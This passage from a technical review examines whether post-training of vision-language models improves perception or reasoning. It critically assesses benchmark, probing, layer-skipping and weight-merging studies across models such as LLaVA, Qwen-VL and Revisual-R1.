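The diagram column uses the redrawn diagrams. Its ranges are approximate because they are calculated as if the scores before and after training came from independent samples of 926 problems. Chung and colleagues calculated their intervals by comparing answers to the same problems, which usually gives narrower ranges. The probe column is a simple average over ten types of geometric fact, some of which have few questions.

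Reinforcement learning raised the probe average in all six families, while supervised training with images lowered it in both families that used it. Chung and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning primarily improves perception. The results for Revisual-R1 and OVR fit this conclusion, because reinforcement learning added more to their diagram scores than to their text scores. Vision-R1 fits it less well, since its text score rose more than its diagram score (13.4 points against 9.2). On the probes, models improved most consistently at recognising that points lie on one circle, and hardly at all at reading lengths.

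Text-only supervised training mainly improved reasoning, but most of that improvement did not carry over to diagrams. After this step, Revisual-R1 solved 62.3% of the problems from text but 39.2% from diagrams. It therefore solved at least 23% of the problems from the text but not from the diagram, compared with at least 6% for the starting checkpoint. Such a model has fewer reasoning errors and more perception or multimodal-specific errors under the MathLens scheme, even if it perceives and combines facts exactly as well as before.

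Supervised training with images may have produced poor results because of the examples rather than the method. Vision-R1's training solutions averaged 822 tokens, compared with 8,208 in a widely used text-only mathematics set, so they probably involved much less reasoning. Some of the damage was also harder to detect with familiar pictures. This training lowered Vision-R1's score only from 34.7% to 34.3% on the original textbook diagrams, but from 33.2% to 26.8% on the redrawn ones.

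### Can reasoning improve a perception score?

Training on text alone raised the probe scores about as much as reinforcement learning did. Chung and colleagues suggest that it teaches models to reconsider what they first perceived. In the responses of two models, phrases such as "Wait" were more common on probes that the models got right only after training than on probes they had also got right before. This is weak evidence, because the newly solved probes were harder for the starting checkpoint, and models may produce such phrases more often on hard questions whether or not the phrases help.

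The written responses are more informative. In one probe, the models had to identify the angle marked 25° as YVW or ZVY. The starting checkpoint chose ZVY. After text-only training, Revisual-R1 considered both options, noted that no line joined V to Z, and correctly chose YVW. On another probe, a trained model decided which points lay on a line partly by citing "typical geometric setups". This suggests that a model can pass a probe by inferring what a diagram probably contains, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better perception.

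Models also do not reliably correct mistakes by reconsidering the image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten reasoning models on questions that each model otherwise answered correctly. They inserted a false statement about the image, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of the model's written reasoning. The models recovered on 50% of questions about natural scenes, 69% about charts and 78% about mathematics problems shown as images. When a written description replaced the natural scene, they recovered 86% of the time.

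Models that accepted the false statement still attended to the relevant object but almost never questioned the statement, so inattention to the image does not seem to be the cause. The higher recovery rate in mathematics makes Chung and colleagues' explanation more plausible for geometry than for photographs, although Lyu and colleagues mostly used images of written problems. They also found that supervised fine-tuning on examples of recovery taught models to check the image.

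### PARA: which errors could be corrected?

In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how many of a model's errors would be corrected by better perception and how many by better reasoning. They applied their method, PARA, to 4 models and 17 benchmarks, using 200 questions from each benchmark.

Suppose a model gets the sales question wrong. A stronger model then describes the chart without seeing the question, to test whether better perception would help. The original model answers again, once from the description alone and once from both the description and the chart. If either answer is right, the error belongs to a set $P$.

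Yang and colleagues test whether better reasoning would fix an error by having the original model describe the chart without seeing the question, then having a stronger model answer from that description. The error belongs to a set $R$ if this answer is right and the stronger model can also answer correctly from the chart itself. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna as the stronger models, and an error is included in $R$ if either one corrects it under these conditions.

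If the model made $n$ errors in total, then

$$\text{perceptual headroom} = \frac{|P|}{n}, \qquad \text{reasoning headroom} = \frac{|R|}{n}$$

In one economics question, Qwen3-VL-4B misread the output at which two curves crossed as 500 instead of 400. It answered correctly when given GPT-5.6-Luna's description, which had the right coordinates, so this error belongs to $P$.

A better description and a stronger reasoner can each correct the same error. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. A better description corrects 40, a stronger reasoner corrects 30, and 20 of these errors are in both groups. Perceptual headroom is 40% and reasoning headroom is 30%, but together they cover only 50 errors, not 70, because adding them counts the shared 20 twice.

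In the sales chart example, the model's own description may list 40, 55 and 70 correctly, which lets a stronger model work out the rise of 30. The original model may also work out 30 when given the stronger model's description. It could evidently perceive the figures and subtract them, but failed when it had to do both at once. Errors in the overlap therefore resemble the multimodal-specific errors in MathLens. The published figures imply that about a third of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors on MMMU were in the overlap, though some of these corrections may be lucky guesses on a second attempt.

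### How well the headroom measure works

Reasoning headroom depends on the model's description faithfully recording what it perceives. To check this, Yang and colleagues compared each model's accuracy when answering from the image with its accuracy when answering from its own description. Across models and benchmarks, the two accuracies were closely correlated ($R^2 = 0.97$), with a slope above 0.90. Answering from descriptions lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1 to 3.4 points across the four models.

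This is weaker support than the $R^2$ suggests. A high value mainly requires that easy benchmarks stay easy and hard ones stay hard. A model could score 60% both ways and still get different questions right each time. Questions that models can answer without any image would also raise the agreement, because even an empty description would be enough to answer them. A no-image score for each benchmark would show the size of this effect.

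The method also slightly favours perceptual headroom over reasoning headroom, so small differences between the two may mean little. A model gets up to four new attempts with better descriptions, but the stronger reasoners get only two, and their answers count only if they can also solve the question from the image.

The differences on MathVista, a test of mathematics with charts and diagrams, were larger. On MathVerse, they went the other way:

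| Model | MathVista: perceptual | MathVista: reasoning | MathVerse: perceptual | MathVerse: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 24% | 9% | 21% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 15% | 6% | 20% | 29% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 22% | 8% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18% | 9% | 19% | 23% |

Perceptual headroom exceeded reasoning headroom on MathVista for all four models. Yang and colleagues take this as a warning that a benchmark's label does not show what limits a model on it. But the error counts are small. If Qwen3-VL-4B got half of its 200 MathVista questions wrong, its figures in the table would correspond to 15 errors in one set and 6 in the other.

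The published figures imply that 74% to 82% of errors on MathVista remained whether the model received help with perception or with reasoning. Some of those questions may have needed both kinds of help at once, which PARA never provides. Others may have failed on format, because the marking program required an exact match with the reference answer.

### Do gains from reinforcement learning shrink as perceptual headroom grows?

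Yang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and tested them on seven benchmarks. Relative gains were smaller on benchmarks where the starting checkpoint had more perceptual headroom, and larger where the stronger reasoners could correct a larger share of the errors in $P$ and $R$ combined. They concluded that current reinforcement learning uses reasoning headroom more effectively than perceptual headroom.

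The negative correlation between perceptual headroom and relative gain from GRPO comes mostly from one benchmark, MATH-Vision. Across all seven benchmarks, the correlation is about −0.65 for the smaller model and −0.5 for the larger, but without MATH-Vision both are close to zero. MATH-Vision had the least perceptual headroom for both models and by far the largest relative gains, at 34% for the smaller and 22% for the larger. The smaller model scored only 13.5% on it at the start, so a rise of 4.6 points was a large relative gain.

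Scores on PerceptionBench, a test of simple visual judgements, support the conclusion more directly. GRPO lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 22.7 to 21.3 and raised the 4-billion-parameter model's from 24.8 to 25.7. Yang and colleagues think the reward affects where a model looks only indirectly, through the words it writes. They added a loss term that trains the model to attend, in its weaker attempts, to the same parts of the image as in the best attempt in the group. This raised the smaller model's score to 24.4 and the larger model's to 27.9.

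After GRPO training, perceptual headroom fell on only two of the seven benchmarks, but this measure can mislead because its denominator, the total number of errors, also changes. If a model begins with 100 errors, 40 of them in $P$, and training corrects 20 of the other 60, perceptual headroom rises from 40% to 50% with no change in perception. Counting the errors in $P$ as a share of all questions would avoid this problem.

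### When a model can do both parts but not the whole

Charts provide some of the clearest evidence on failures to combine perception and reasoning. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same question in three ways. For the sales chart, the model would first list the two figures it needs, then calculate the rise from the correct figures without the chart, and finally answer directly from the chart. None of the three prompts asked for written reasoning.

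For 40.2–75.6% of the wrong direct answers, the model had passed both other tests on the same question. Fine-tuning the models to write down the relevant figures before answering corrected 90.2–99.6% of these failures. Instruction tuning could produce a similar gain by teaching a model to write out what it perceives before it answers. The model's chart score would then rise even if it read single values and calculated no better.

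Most models in MathLens wrote out their reasoning, so missing notes are a less likely explanation for their multimodal-specific errors. Wang and colleagues raise a different concern, that probes about isolated details cannot show whether a model has recovered everything a question requires. Chung and colleagues reply that their probes cover every fact used in the formal solution. But each probe specifies which fact to look for, whereas in the full problem the model must find the relevant facts itself.

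Models may fail to combine facts even when no image is involved. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) asked models to choose items from a grid of cards within limits on cost, weight and other properties. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly in isolation but made a valid choice on only 19.75% of the eight-card grids. Given the same facts as text, it still managed only 33.5%. Most of these failures would count as reasoning errors in MathLens, because the model also fails the text version. In *Compose and Fuse* (2025), by contrast, models recognised facts almost perfectly and reasoned well from text, but did much worse when one prompt required both recognition and reasoning.

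The training method may affect a model's ability to combine skills. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on separate skills and tested them on tasks that needed several skills together. Reinforcement learning worked better than supervised training, and having the model describe the image before reasoning improved results further.

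### Why the MathLens and PARA results can both be true

Chung and colleagues measured whether perception scores rose after training, while Yang and colleagues measured whether training helped most where perception was the main obstacle. Reinforcement learning could improve perception slightly in every model and still leave most perception errors in place. For example, VL-Rethinker's average on the MathLens probes rose only from 63.6% to 67.2%, where chance is 50%.

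The two studies also use different material. In geometry, one fact often constrains another, so a model that reasons better can infer some of what it failed to perceive. It can't infer a car's colour that way. When Chung and colleagues repeated their analysis on 107 problems from other subjects, most changes still involved perception errors, but the gains were less stable.

The gray-canvas experiments suggest another reason for caution about perception scores. Ye and colleagues tested their geometry-trained 3-billion-parameter models on plots. On questions that marked a point and asked for its value, training on real images added 14.3 points and training on gray canvases added 13.8, so almost none of the gain can have come from practice with images. On questions that only named a point, so the model had to find it first, training on real images added 1.8 points, too little to distinguish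 from zero. In two much longer runs with real images, accuracy on these questions fell from 45.5% to about 41%, while the geometry score more than doubled.

Reinforcement learning can still teach perception when a model needs to read the image to earn the reward. Ye and colleagues made plots and wrote questions that a model can hardly ever answer without seeing them, such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is. Training on these plots raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a shorter comparison, training on gray canvases instead produced almost none of the gain. The type of question therefore seems to matter more than whether the method is reinforcement learning.

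Earlier evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves perception unchanged is weaker. *Perception-R1* (2025) used 50 MathVista problems to compare models before and after training and found no significant difference in perception. In one of the two comparisons, the models differed on only six problems, which split five to one. That split is not significant with so few problems, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

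Evidence from inside the models also suggests that reinforcement learning helps them use visual information better without encoding more of it. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reports that this training made visual facts easier to recover from the language model's layers but not from the vision encoder. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) likewise traces the gains mainly to the middle and later layers.

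### What this implies for instruction tuning

Almost all of these results concern training applied after instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both applied reinforcement learning to Instruct models, and six of the seven main families in MathLens also started from Instruct models, so their gains are not evidence of what instruction tuning did.

GLM-4.1V-9B is the exception in MathLens, because Chung and colleagues compared its pre-trained checkpoint with the finished reasoning model. Its score rose from 40.0% to 69.2% on the text version and from 44.7% to 59.9% on the diagram version, and its probe average rose from 70.0% to 84.2%. Reasoning and measured perception both improved, but the comparison covers all of GLM's post-training, so it cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The pre-trained checkpoint did worse with text than with diagrams, although the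 text stated every fact. The stiff wording of the descriptions or the answer format may have lowered its text score, so part of the text gain may not be better reasoning.

The most direct evidence on supervised training comes from *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and InternVL3.5-2B on images of Sudoku and graph-colouring puzzles. Each training response first transcribed the image and then solved the puzzle. To measure reasoning separately, they gave the model a correct transcription and let it continue. Both models started near zero on perception and reasoning. On Sudoku, supervised training raised Qwen's perception score by 9.8 points and its reasoning score by 43.6. For InternVL, the gains were 0.2 and 44.8.

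The transcriptions made up only about 2% of the tokens in the training responses, so they had little influence on the loss. When Wu and colleagues gave them more weight, the share of puzzles solved from the image rose by 10 to 14 points over ordinary supervised training. Too much weight on perception slowed the gains in reasoning. Reinforcement learning also improved reasoning more than perception, probably because the reward depended more closely on correct reasoning than on correct transcription.

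The perception measure was strict because one wrong cell made the whole transcription count as wrong. A model that read each of the 81 Sudoku cells correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would transcribe fewer than 2% of the grids perfectly. Perception could therefore have improved considerably without raising the score.

Much ordinary instruction tuning also uses shorter responses. When the target is only the letter C, the loss contains no separate signal for reading the bars or for subtracting, whereas most of the loss on a detailed description concerns what is in the image. How much instruction tuning trains perception relative to reasoning may therefore depend partly on how the training responses are written, even when the images and questions are the same.

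## Changes inside the model

Test scores don't show which part of a model has changed. A model that reads charts better after tuning may have an encoder that captures more detail, or a language model that makes better use of the same vectors. Researchers who have the model's weights can examine these parts separately.

The language model is a stack of layers, 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each layer updates one vector per token, counting each image vector as a token. A mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, so information about the height of a bar can pass from the image tokens to the question tokens. The model predicts the next word from the last layer's vector at the final token.

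### Information in the encoder and information in the answer

*Probing* tests whether a fact is recoverable from a model's vectors. Researchers run many images through the model, save the vectors from one layer and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the fact from them. The usual probe is linear:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \, (W h + b)_k$$

Here $h$ is the saved vector, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\hat{y}$ is the answer with the highest score. If a probe can identify the taller of two bars in new charts, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

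*Sophon* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, found a large gap of this kind. Qwen2.5-VL answered about half of the questions correctly, but probes on its vision encoder recovered the spatial information 85–97% of the time. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised the full model's accuracy by about 35 points, while a probe for direction on the encoder's last layer improved by only 5.8 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better use of information the encoder already supplied, although the probe started near 90% and had little room to improve.

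Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared encoders with full models on tasks that require no specialist knowledge. In one task, a photograph has a marked point and a second photograph of the same scene has four candidates. To test the encoder alone, a program chose the candidate whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point. The results for CLIP, the encoder used in LLaVA, include a no-image control:

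| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer? | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match a point in two photographs | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Match an art style | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |

On the first two tasks, the full model did little or no better with the photographs than without them. The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because Fu and colleagues told the program which parts of the image to compare, while the full model had to find the marked points and match them to their letters.

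The language model in these experiments had also never been adapted to images, because training had updated only the connector. To find out which part limited performance, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of trainable weights each time. Tuning the language model helped most on nearly every task and increased attention to the marked points in the matching tasks.

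Some of that improvement may have come from answer format. Before tuning, the models strongly favoured certain option letters, and tuning the language model mostly removed this bias. However, freezing the model and learning a short set of extra input vectors from 1,000 examples helped very little. This should have helped more if the model had only needed to know what kind of answer to give. Fu and colleagues also found gaps between encoder and full model in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoders together with the language models, so instruction tuning evidently does not always remove these gaps.

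Useful information can also go unused after it reaches the language model. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct about diagrams of labelled shapes joined by arrows. The model identified an arrow's colour 80.6% of the time but its direction only 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probes could hardly recover the direction from single vectors in the encoder, but they did better inside the language model, at the words of the question that named the two shapes. The language model had apparently gathered information about the direction but failed to use it in its answer. However, Yoshida and colleagues counted any probe accuracy above guessing as success, so the information may have been weak.

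The gap also appears in ordinary object recognition. *Blinded by Language*, a 2025 comparison across several benchmarks, found full models 10–15% less accurate at this than their own vision encoders, but better at counting and at understanding relations between objects. The paper attributes part of the recognition gap to how free-text answers were scored. The models may therefore lose accuracy when they use the encoder's output or when they put it into words.

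### Where images enter the language model

If instruction tuning improves the use of visual information, it should change the layers where the model combines that information with the text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) looked for those layers in models including LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B.

In one technique, *layer skipping*, they carried the image vectors unchanged past a group of layers and prevented the text from using them there. If the answers stay just as accurate, the model did not need those layers to process the image. In the other, *attention knockout*, they left image processing unchanged but stopped information from passing from image to text. They did this by setting the attention score from every text token to every image token to $-\infty$ in each chosen layer, which reduces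 the attention weight to zero.

Skipping the first six layers for the image kept average performance on six benchmarks above 90%, on a scale where 0% is performance with no image and 100% is normal performance. Skipping about the first half of the layers lowered performance to the no-image level. Skipping five layers at a time did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA, 12 in InternVL2 and 16 in OneVision. For text prompts, skipping only a few early layers ruined the answers. Early layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases, and images seem to need little of that processing.

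In a further experiment, Palacios and colleagues gave the models image-classification questions with ten options and changed which letter stood for which class, so A might mean "dog" in one question and "cat" in the next. They compared the vectors at the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers, questions with the same correct class had similar vectors whatever the letter, but in later layers the vectors were similar when the correct letter was the same. The models apparently settled on the class first and converted it to a letter afterwards.

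### What instruction tuning changes in those layers

To measure the effect of tuning itself, Palacios and colleagues wrote each question in two versions, one with the picture and one with a caption in its place. If the language model can use a picture as it uses a description, the two versions should produce similarly arranged vectors. They measured this with *information imbalance*:

$$\Delta_{\text{img} \to \text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

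Each of the $N$ questions has a nearest neighbour, the question with the most similar vector when both had pictures. The rank $r_i$ is that neighbour's place in the order of similarity when both had captions, so $r_i = 1$ if it is still the nearest. The total is close to 0 when the questions have the same arrangement with pictures as with captions, and about 1 when the two arrangements are unrelated.

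After instruction tuning, picture and caption versions predicted each other much better than before, mainly in the middle layers (roughly 6 to 13 in LLaVA, 8 to 13 in InternVL2 and 16 to 22 in OneVision). Both versions contained the same question, which could explain some of the similarity but does not easily explain the increase, because the wording was also the same before tuning.

Palacios and colleagues then repeated the instruction tuning of LLaVA and OneVision while training only some of the language model's layers. One version trained the middle layers, 6 to 16 of LLaVA's 32 and 8 to 25 of OneVision's 36. Another trained all the others. Both also trained the connector, and the OneVision versions trained the encoder. The scores are percentages of what the fully tuned model achieved:

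| Tests | LLaVA, middle layers | LLaVA, other layers | OneVision, middle layers | OneVision, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Captioning | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All tests | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |

These results are evidence against a simple version of the format account, in which instruction tuning mainly teaches models to write the right letter. Training the late layers should then have been enough. LLaVA did worse when training included the late layers but not the middle ones, especially on multiple-choice questions, even though this version had almost twice as many trainable layers. Format could still play some part, since the middle layers may help determine what kind of answer the model gives.

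Tuning the middle layers helped most on benchmarks where models depended heavily on the image. Its advantage over tuning the other layers correlated with this dependence at about 0.5 for both models. On MMMU and ScienceQA, where models do better with text alone, the advantage shrank or slightly reversed. This suggests that the middle layers learn to use visual information, as the perception account predicts for a model like LLaVA.

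The percentages don't measure how much of the tuning gain each version recovered, because there are no scores without this tuning for comparison. If LLaVA would have reached 80% of its final score without it, training the middle layers recovered 18.9 of the 20 missing percentage points, and training the other layers recovered 13.7. If it would have reached 90%, the figures are 8.9 and 3.7 of the 10 missing points. The middle layers' advantage could therefore be modest or very large. It was smaller for OneVision, and on captioning the other layers did slightly better.

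### Instruction following and brain recordings

*Correlating Instruction-Tuning (in Multi-Modal Models) with Vision-Language Processing (in the Brain)* (Oota, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) compares BLIP-2, a vision-language model, with InstructBLIP, its instruction-tuned version, by using both to predict human brain activity. The researchers gave both models photographs with ten different instructions, such as naming the dominant colour, counting animals or describing an interaction.

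BLIP-2's replies stayed close to captions whatever the instruction, though some were just "Yes", "No" or a colour. InstructBLIP gave fuller replies that suited the instruction, which is a clear change in alignment behaviour.

The brain data came from four people who each viewed 10,000 photographs in a scanner that measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. For each photograph and instruction, Oota and colleagues averaged a model's internal vectors over the words of its reply. They trained a linear model to predict activity in the visual cortex from this average and tested it on 1,000 other photographs. InstructBLIP's vectors predicted the activity better than BLIP-2's, by a larger margin for the instruction about interactions than for captioning.

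Oota and colleagues attribute this to better visual understanding, but much of the difference may come from what the models wrote. A one-word reply such as "yellow" gives little basis for predicting the brain's response to a whole scene. InstructBLIP predicted brain activity less well when it received no instruction, even though its weights and the photographs were the same. The participants had looked at the photographs without following any of the instructions, so their brain activity can't show whether a model focused on the right detail for each task. The captioning result is the fairest comparison because both models were writing captions. InstructBLIP's smaller lead there could reflect a somewhat richer representation of the image.

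### Does reinforcement learning improve vision or reasoning?

Li and colleagues, in their "Frankenstein-style" analysis *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, took models apart by layer and recombined them. They studied three families that all began from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. The developers had added a stage of supervised training and then reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues scored each stage in three ways:

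- *Vision* is the share of general image questions that the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image.
- *Vision-to-reasoning* is the share of visual mathematics questions that it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description with a black image.
- *Reasoning* is accuracy on text-only mathematics.

| Family | Score | Starting checkpoint | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
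|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | Vision | 38 | 47 | 42 |
| OpenMMReasoner | Vision-to-reasoning | 46 | 55 | 61 |
| OpenMMReasoner | Reasoning | 63 | 78 | 78 |
| MMR1 | Vision | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| MMR1 | Vision-to-reasoning | 46 | 46 | 54 |
| MMR1 | Reasoning | 63 | 60 | 62 |
| Revisual-R1 | Vision | 38 | 40 | 35 |
| Revisual-R1 | Vision-to-reasoning | 46 | 56 | 59 |
| Revisual-R1 | Reasoning | 63 | 81 | 88 |

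Average scores on four visual reasoning benchmarks rose at every stage in all three families. Vision and reasoning scores rose less consistently. After reinforcement learning, the vision score fell in two families, while the vision-to-reasoning score rose in all three. A rising benchmark average can therefore hide different changes in different models.

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per test. With that many questions, the standard error of a difference between two scores can be as large as 7 points. The increases in reasoning scores after supervised training are large enough to take seriously, but most of the changes after reinforcement learning are not.

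The vision score can also fall without vision getting worse. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 20 of those correctly with a black image too, giving a vision score of 40. If training raises these numbers to 65 and 30, the score falls to 35 even though the model answers more questions correctly with the image. This may partly explain why Revisual-R1's vision score fell after reinforcement learning while its results on MathLens's perception probes improved. Another possible reason is that MathLens uses geometry diagrams instead of general images.

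### Locating vision, reasoning and the changes from training

Li and colleagues swapped image tokens to find where the starting checkpoint uses visual information. They made pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects. While the model processed one image, they replaced that image's token vectors at a chosen layer with those from the other image. If the answer changed, the model was still taking that information from the image tokens at that layer or later. If the answer stayed the same, the information had probably already moved to the text tokens.

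Swaps affected object recognition mainly in the early layers, but their effect on reading text, counting and locating objects continued into the middle layers. To find where reasoning happens, Li and colleagues skipped one layer at a time while the model solved text-only maths problems. Errors increased most when they skipped late layers. But they limited replies to 128 tokens, which is too short for many of the harder problems.

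These results are compatible with those of Palacios and colleagues, who could skip early layers for the image with little loss. An early swap changes what every later layer receives, so it can alter the answer even if the early layers barely process the image. Skipping layers is the better test of where processing happens, while swapping shows how long the model still depends on the image tokens.

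Li and colleagues also *compared weights* before and after training. For each layer, they subtracted the old weights from the new ones to get a matrix of changes, $\Delta W$, and calculated its overall size:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

Both supervised training and reinforcement learning changed the middle layers most. In the middle and late layers, the changes from reinforcement learning were concentrated in fewer independent directions, which suggests a narrower adjustment. The trained models' reasoning tokens also attended more to image tokens in the later layers. More attention does not guarantee more accurate reading, and the size of a weight change doesn't show whether it helps.

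### Merging and freezing layers

*Merging* tests whether changes in particular layers improve a model. Li and colleagues divided the 28 layers of the language model into early, middle and late thirds. They then copied some thirds from the reinforcement-learned model into the supervised one, without further training. The table shows how the vision-to-reasoning score and then the reasoning score changed from the supervised model:

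| Layers from the reinforcement-learned model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | Revisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and late | +4, +3 | +5, +1 | +3, +4 |
| Early and middle | +8, 0 | +4, +4 | +2, +3 |
| Early only | +2, −5 | +10, +19 | 0, +4 |
| All | +6, 0 | +8, +2 | +3, +7 |

Copying the middle and late layers was the only combination that raised both scores in every family. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves reasoning and its connection with vision by changing these layers. The vision score, however, fell by 5 and 7 points in two families and rose by 2 in the third.

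The evidence that the late layers are special is weak. Copying the early and middle layers did almost as well, and in MMR1 the early layers alone gave much larger gains than the middle and late ones. That mixture of the two models scored 17 points higher on reasoning than the complete reinforcement-learned model, which suggests that something other than reasoning ability, such as the length or form of the answers, affected some of the scores.

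*Freezing* tests whether a group of layers has to change during training. Li and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning of OpenMMReasoner while holding one third of the layers fixed:

| Model | Vision | Vision-to-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning, all layers trained | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
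| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

Freezing the early layers did no harm, which supports the view that reinforcement learning does not need to change them. With the late layers frozen, the reasoning score still rose by 8 points, as much as in ordinary training, and most of the vision-to-reasoning gain remained. These results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains. The middle layers may matter for vision, since the vision score was 8 points lower when they were frozen, but this is a small difference for a test of this size.

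The freezing experiment also used different conditions. The supervised OpenMMReasoner model scored 26 on reasoning there and 78 in the merging experiment. The two experiments are stronger evidence that the middle layers play a role than that seeing and reasoning are precisely divided.

### Can post-training improve the encoder?

The Frankenstein-style analysis concentrated on the language model, while Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) examined the encoder in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*. Most of their "RL" is direct preference optimisation, and "SFT" is supervised fine-tuning. They first trained complete models on 3.2 million examples that included questions, dialogue and captions. They then continued training with 20,000 preference pairs, using only the chosen responses for supervised fine-tuning.

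Song and colleagues then detached the encoders and tested them with probes. Preference-optimised encoders classified ImageNet photographs better than encoders from supervised training, by 1.83 points in one configuration and 1.96 in another. They were also better at segmentation, identifying what each part of an image shows, by 1.08 points for one version of CLIP. The signals that updated the encoder during preference optimisation focused more on the parts of the image relevant to the question. A check with GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave similar advantages over supervised training, of 1.93 points in classification and 1.83 in segmentation.

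These comparisons are between two kinds of further training, so they don't show how much either one improved the model it started from. One encoder could perform better only because supervised training made the other slightly worse. Preference optimisation also had the rejected responses to learn from, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods received unequal information. Their result is therefore compatible with *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, which found no improvement in the encoder from reinforcement learning.

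Another of their experiments is more informative about instruction tuning. They trained encoders as part of a vision-language model, froze them, and paired each with a fresh copy of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Every new model then received the same training. In the table, each pair of scores is the average over 16 benchmarks followed by the score on text and charts:

| Encoder | Original | Supervised instruction training | Instruction training, then preference optimisation |
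|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 1, 400M | 50.9, 42.3 | 52.2, 45.2 | 53.2, 46.8 |
| SigLIP 2, 400M | 52.4, 46.6 | 54.6, 52.2 | 55.6, 53.9 |
| SigLIP 2, 1B | 53.9, 50.8 | 55.4, 52.8 | 56.7, 54.7 |

Supervised instruction training accounts for more than half of the average gain for each encoder. The new language model had not taken part in that training, so the improvement must have come through the encoder. The gains were largest on text and charts, which suggests that instruction tuning can improve the encoder's perception when developers allow the encoder to change. However, the encoders had been trained with another copy of the same language model, so some of the gain may come from the encoders producing vectors that suit that model. Pairing them with a different language model would test this.

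Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect, because a reward for the final answer trains perception only weakly. Wu and colleagues studied post-training on puzzle images and found that adding a moderate, separate reward for correct perception improved the final answers. When correct labels were unavailable, a reward from a stronger teacher model worked almost as well.

### Does unlocking information count as better perception?

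Because LLaVA's encoder stays frozen, instruction tuning arguably teaches the model to use its existing perception rather than improving it.

The distinction is useful for predicting which kind of training will work. On the Turing Eye Test, for example, training the encoder worked, but training the language model alone did not. When a probe can recover the needed facts from the encoder, as in *Sophon*, tuning the language model is more promising.

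But the presence of information is a poor definition of perception. For an image $X$, the encoder's vectors $Z$ and a fact $Y$ about the image, information theory gives

$$I(Y; Z) \leq I(Y; X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The encoder can't add information about the picture that the pixels lack. Its job is to put some of that information into a form that is easier to use. If the mere presence of information were enough, the unprocessed pixels would already count as perfect perception. The connector and the middle layers of the language model continue the same work, so there is no obvious reason to say that perception stops at the encoder.

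If perception means extracting the facts that a question needs, a model that begins to use the heights of bars has improved its perception, even if its encoder is frozen. But a model that could already write "the 2023 bar is at 70" and only now chooses the matching letter has improved only its answer format. Researchers can separate the cases by asking for the same fact in several forms, such as a number, a comparison and a description. The model has probably become better at extracting the fact if tuning helps with all of them, including forms absent from the training data, but has probably just learned the format if tuning helps only with letters.
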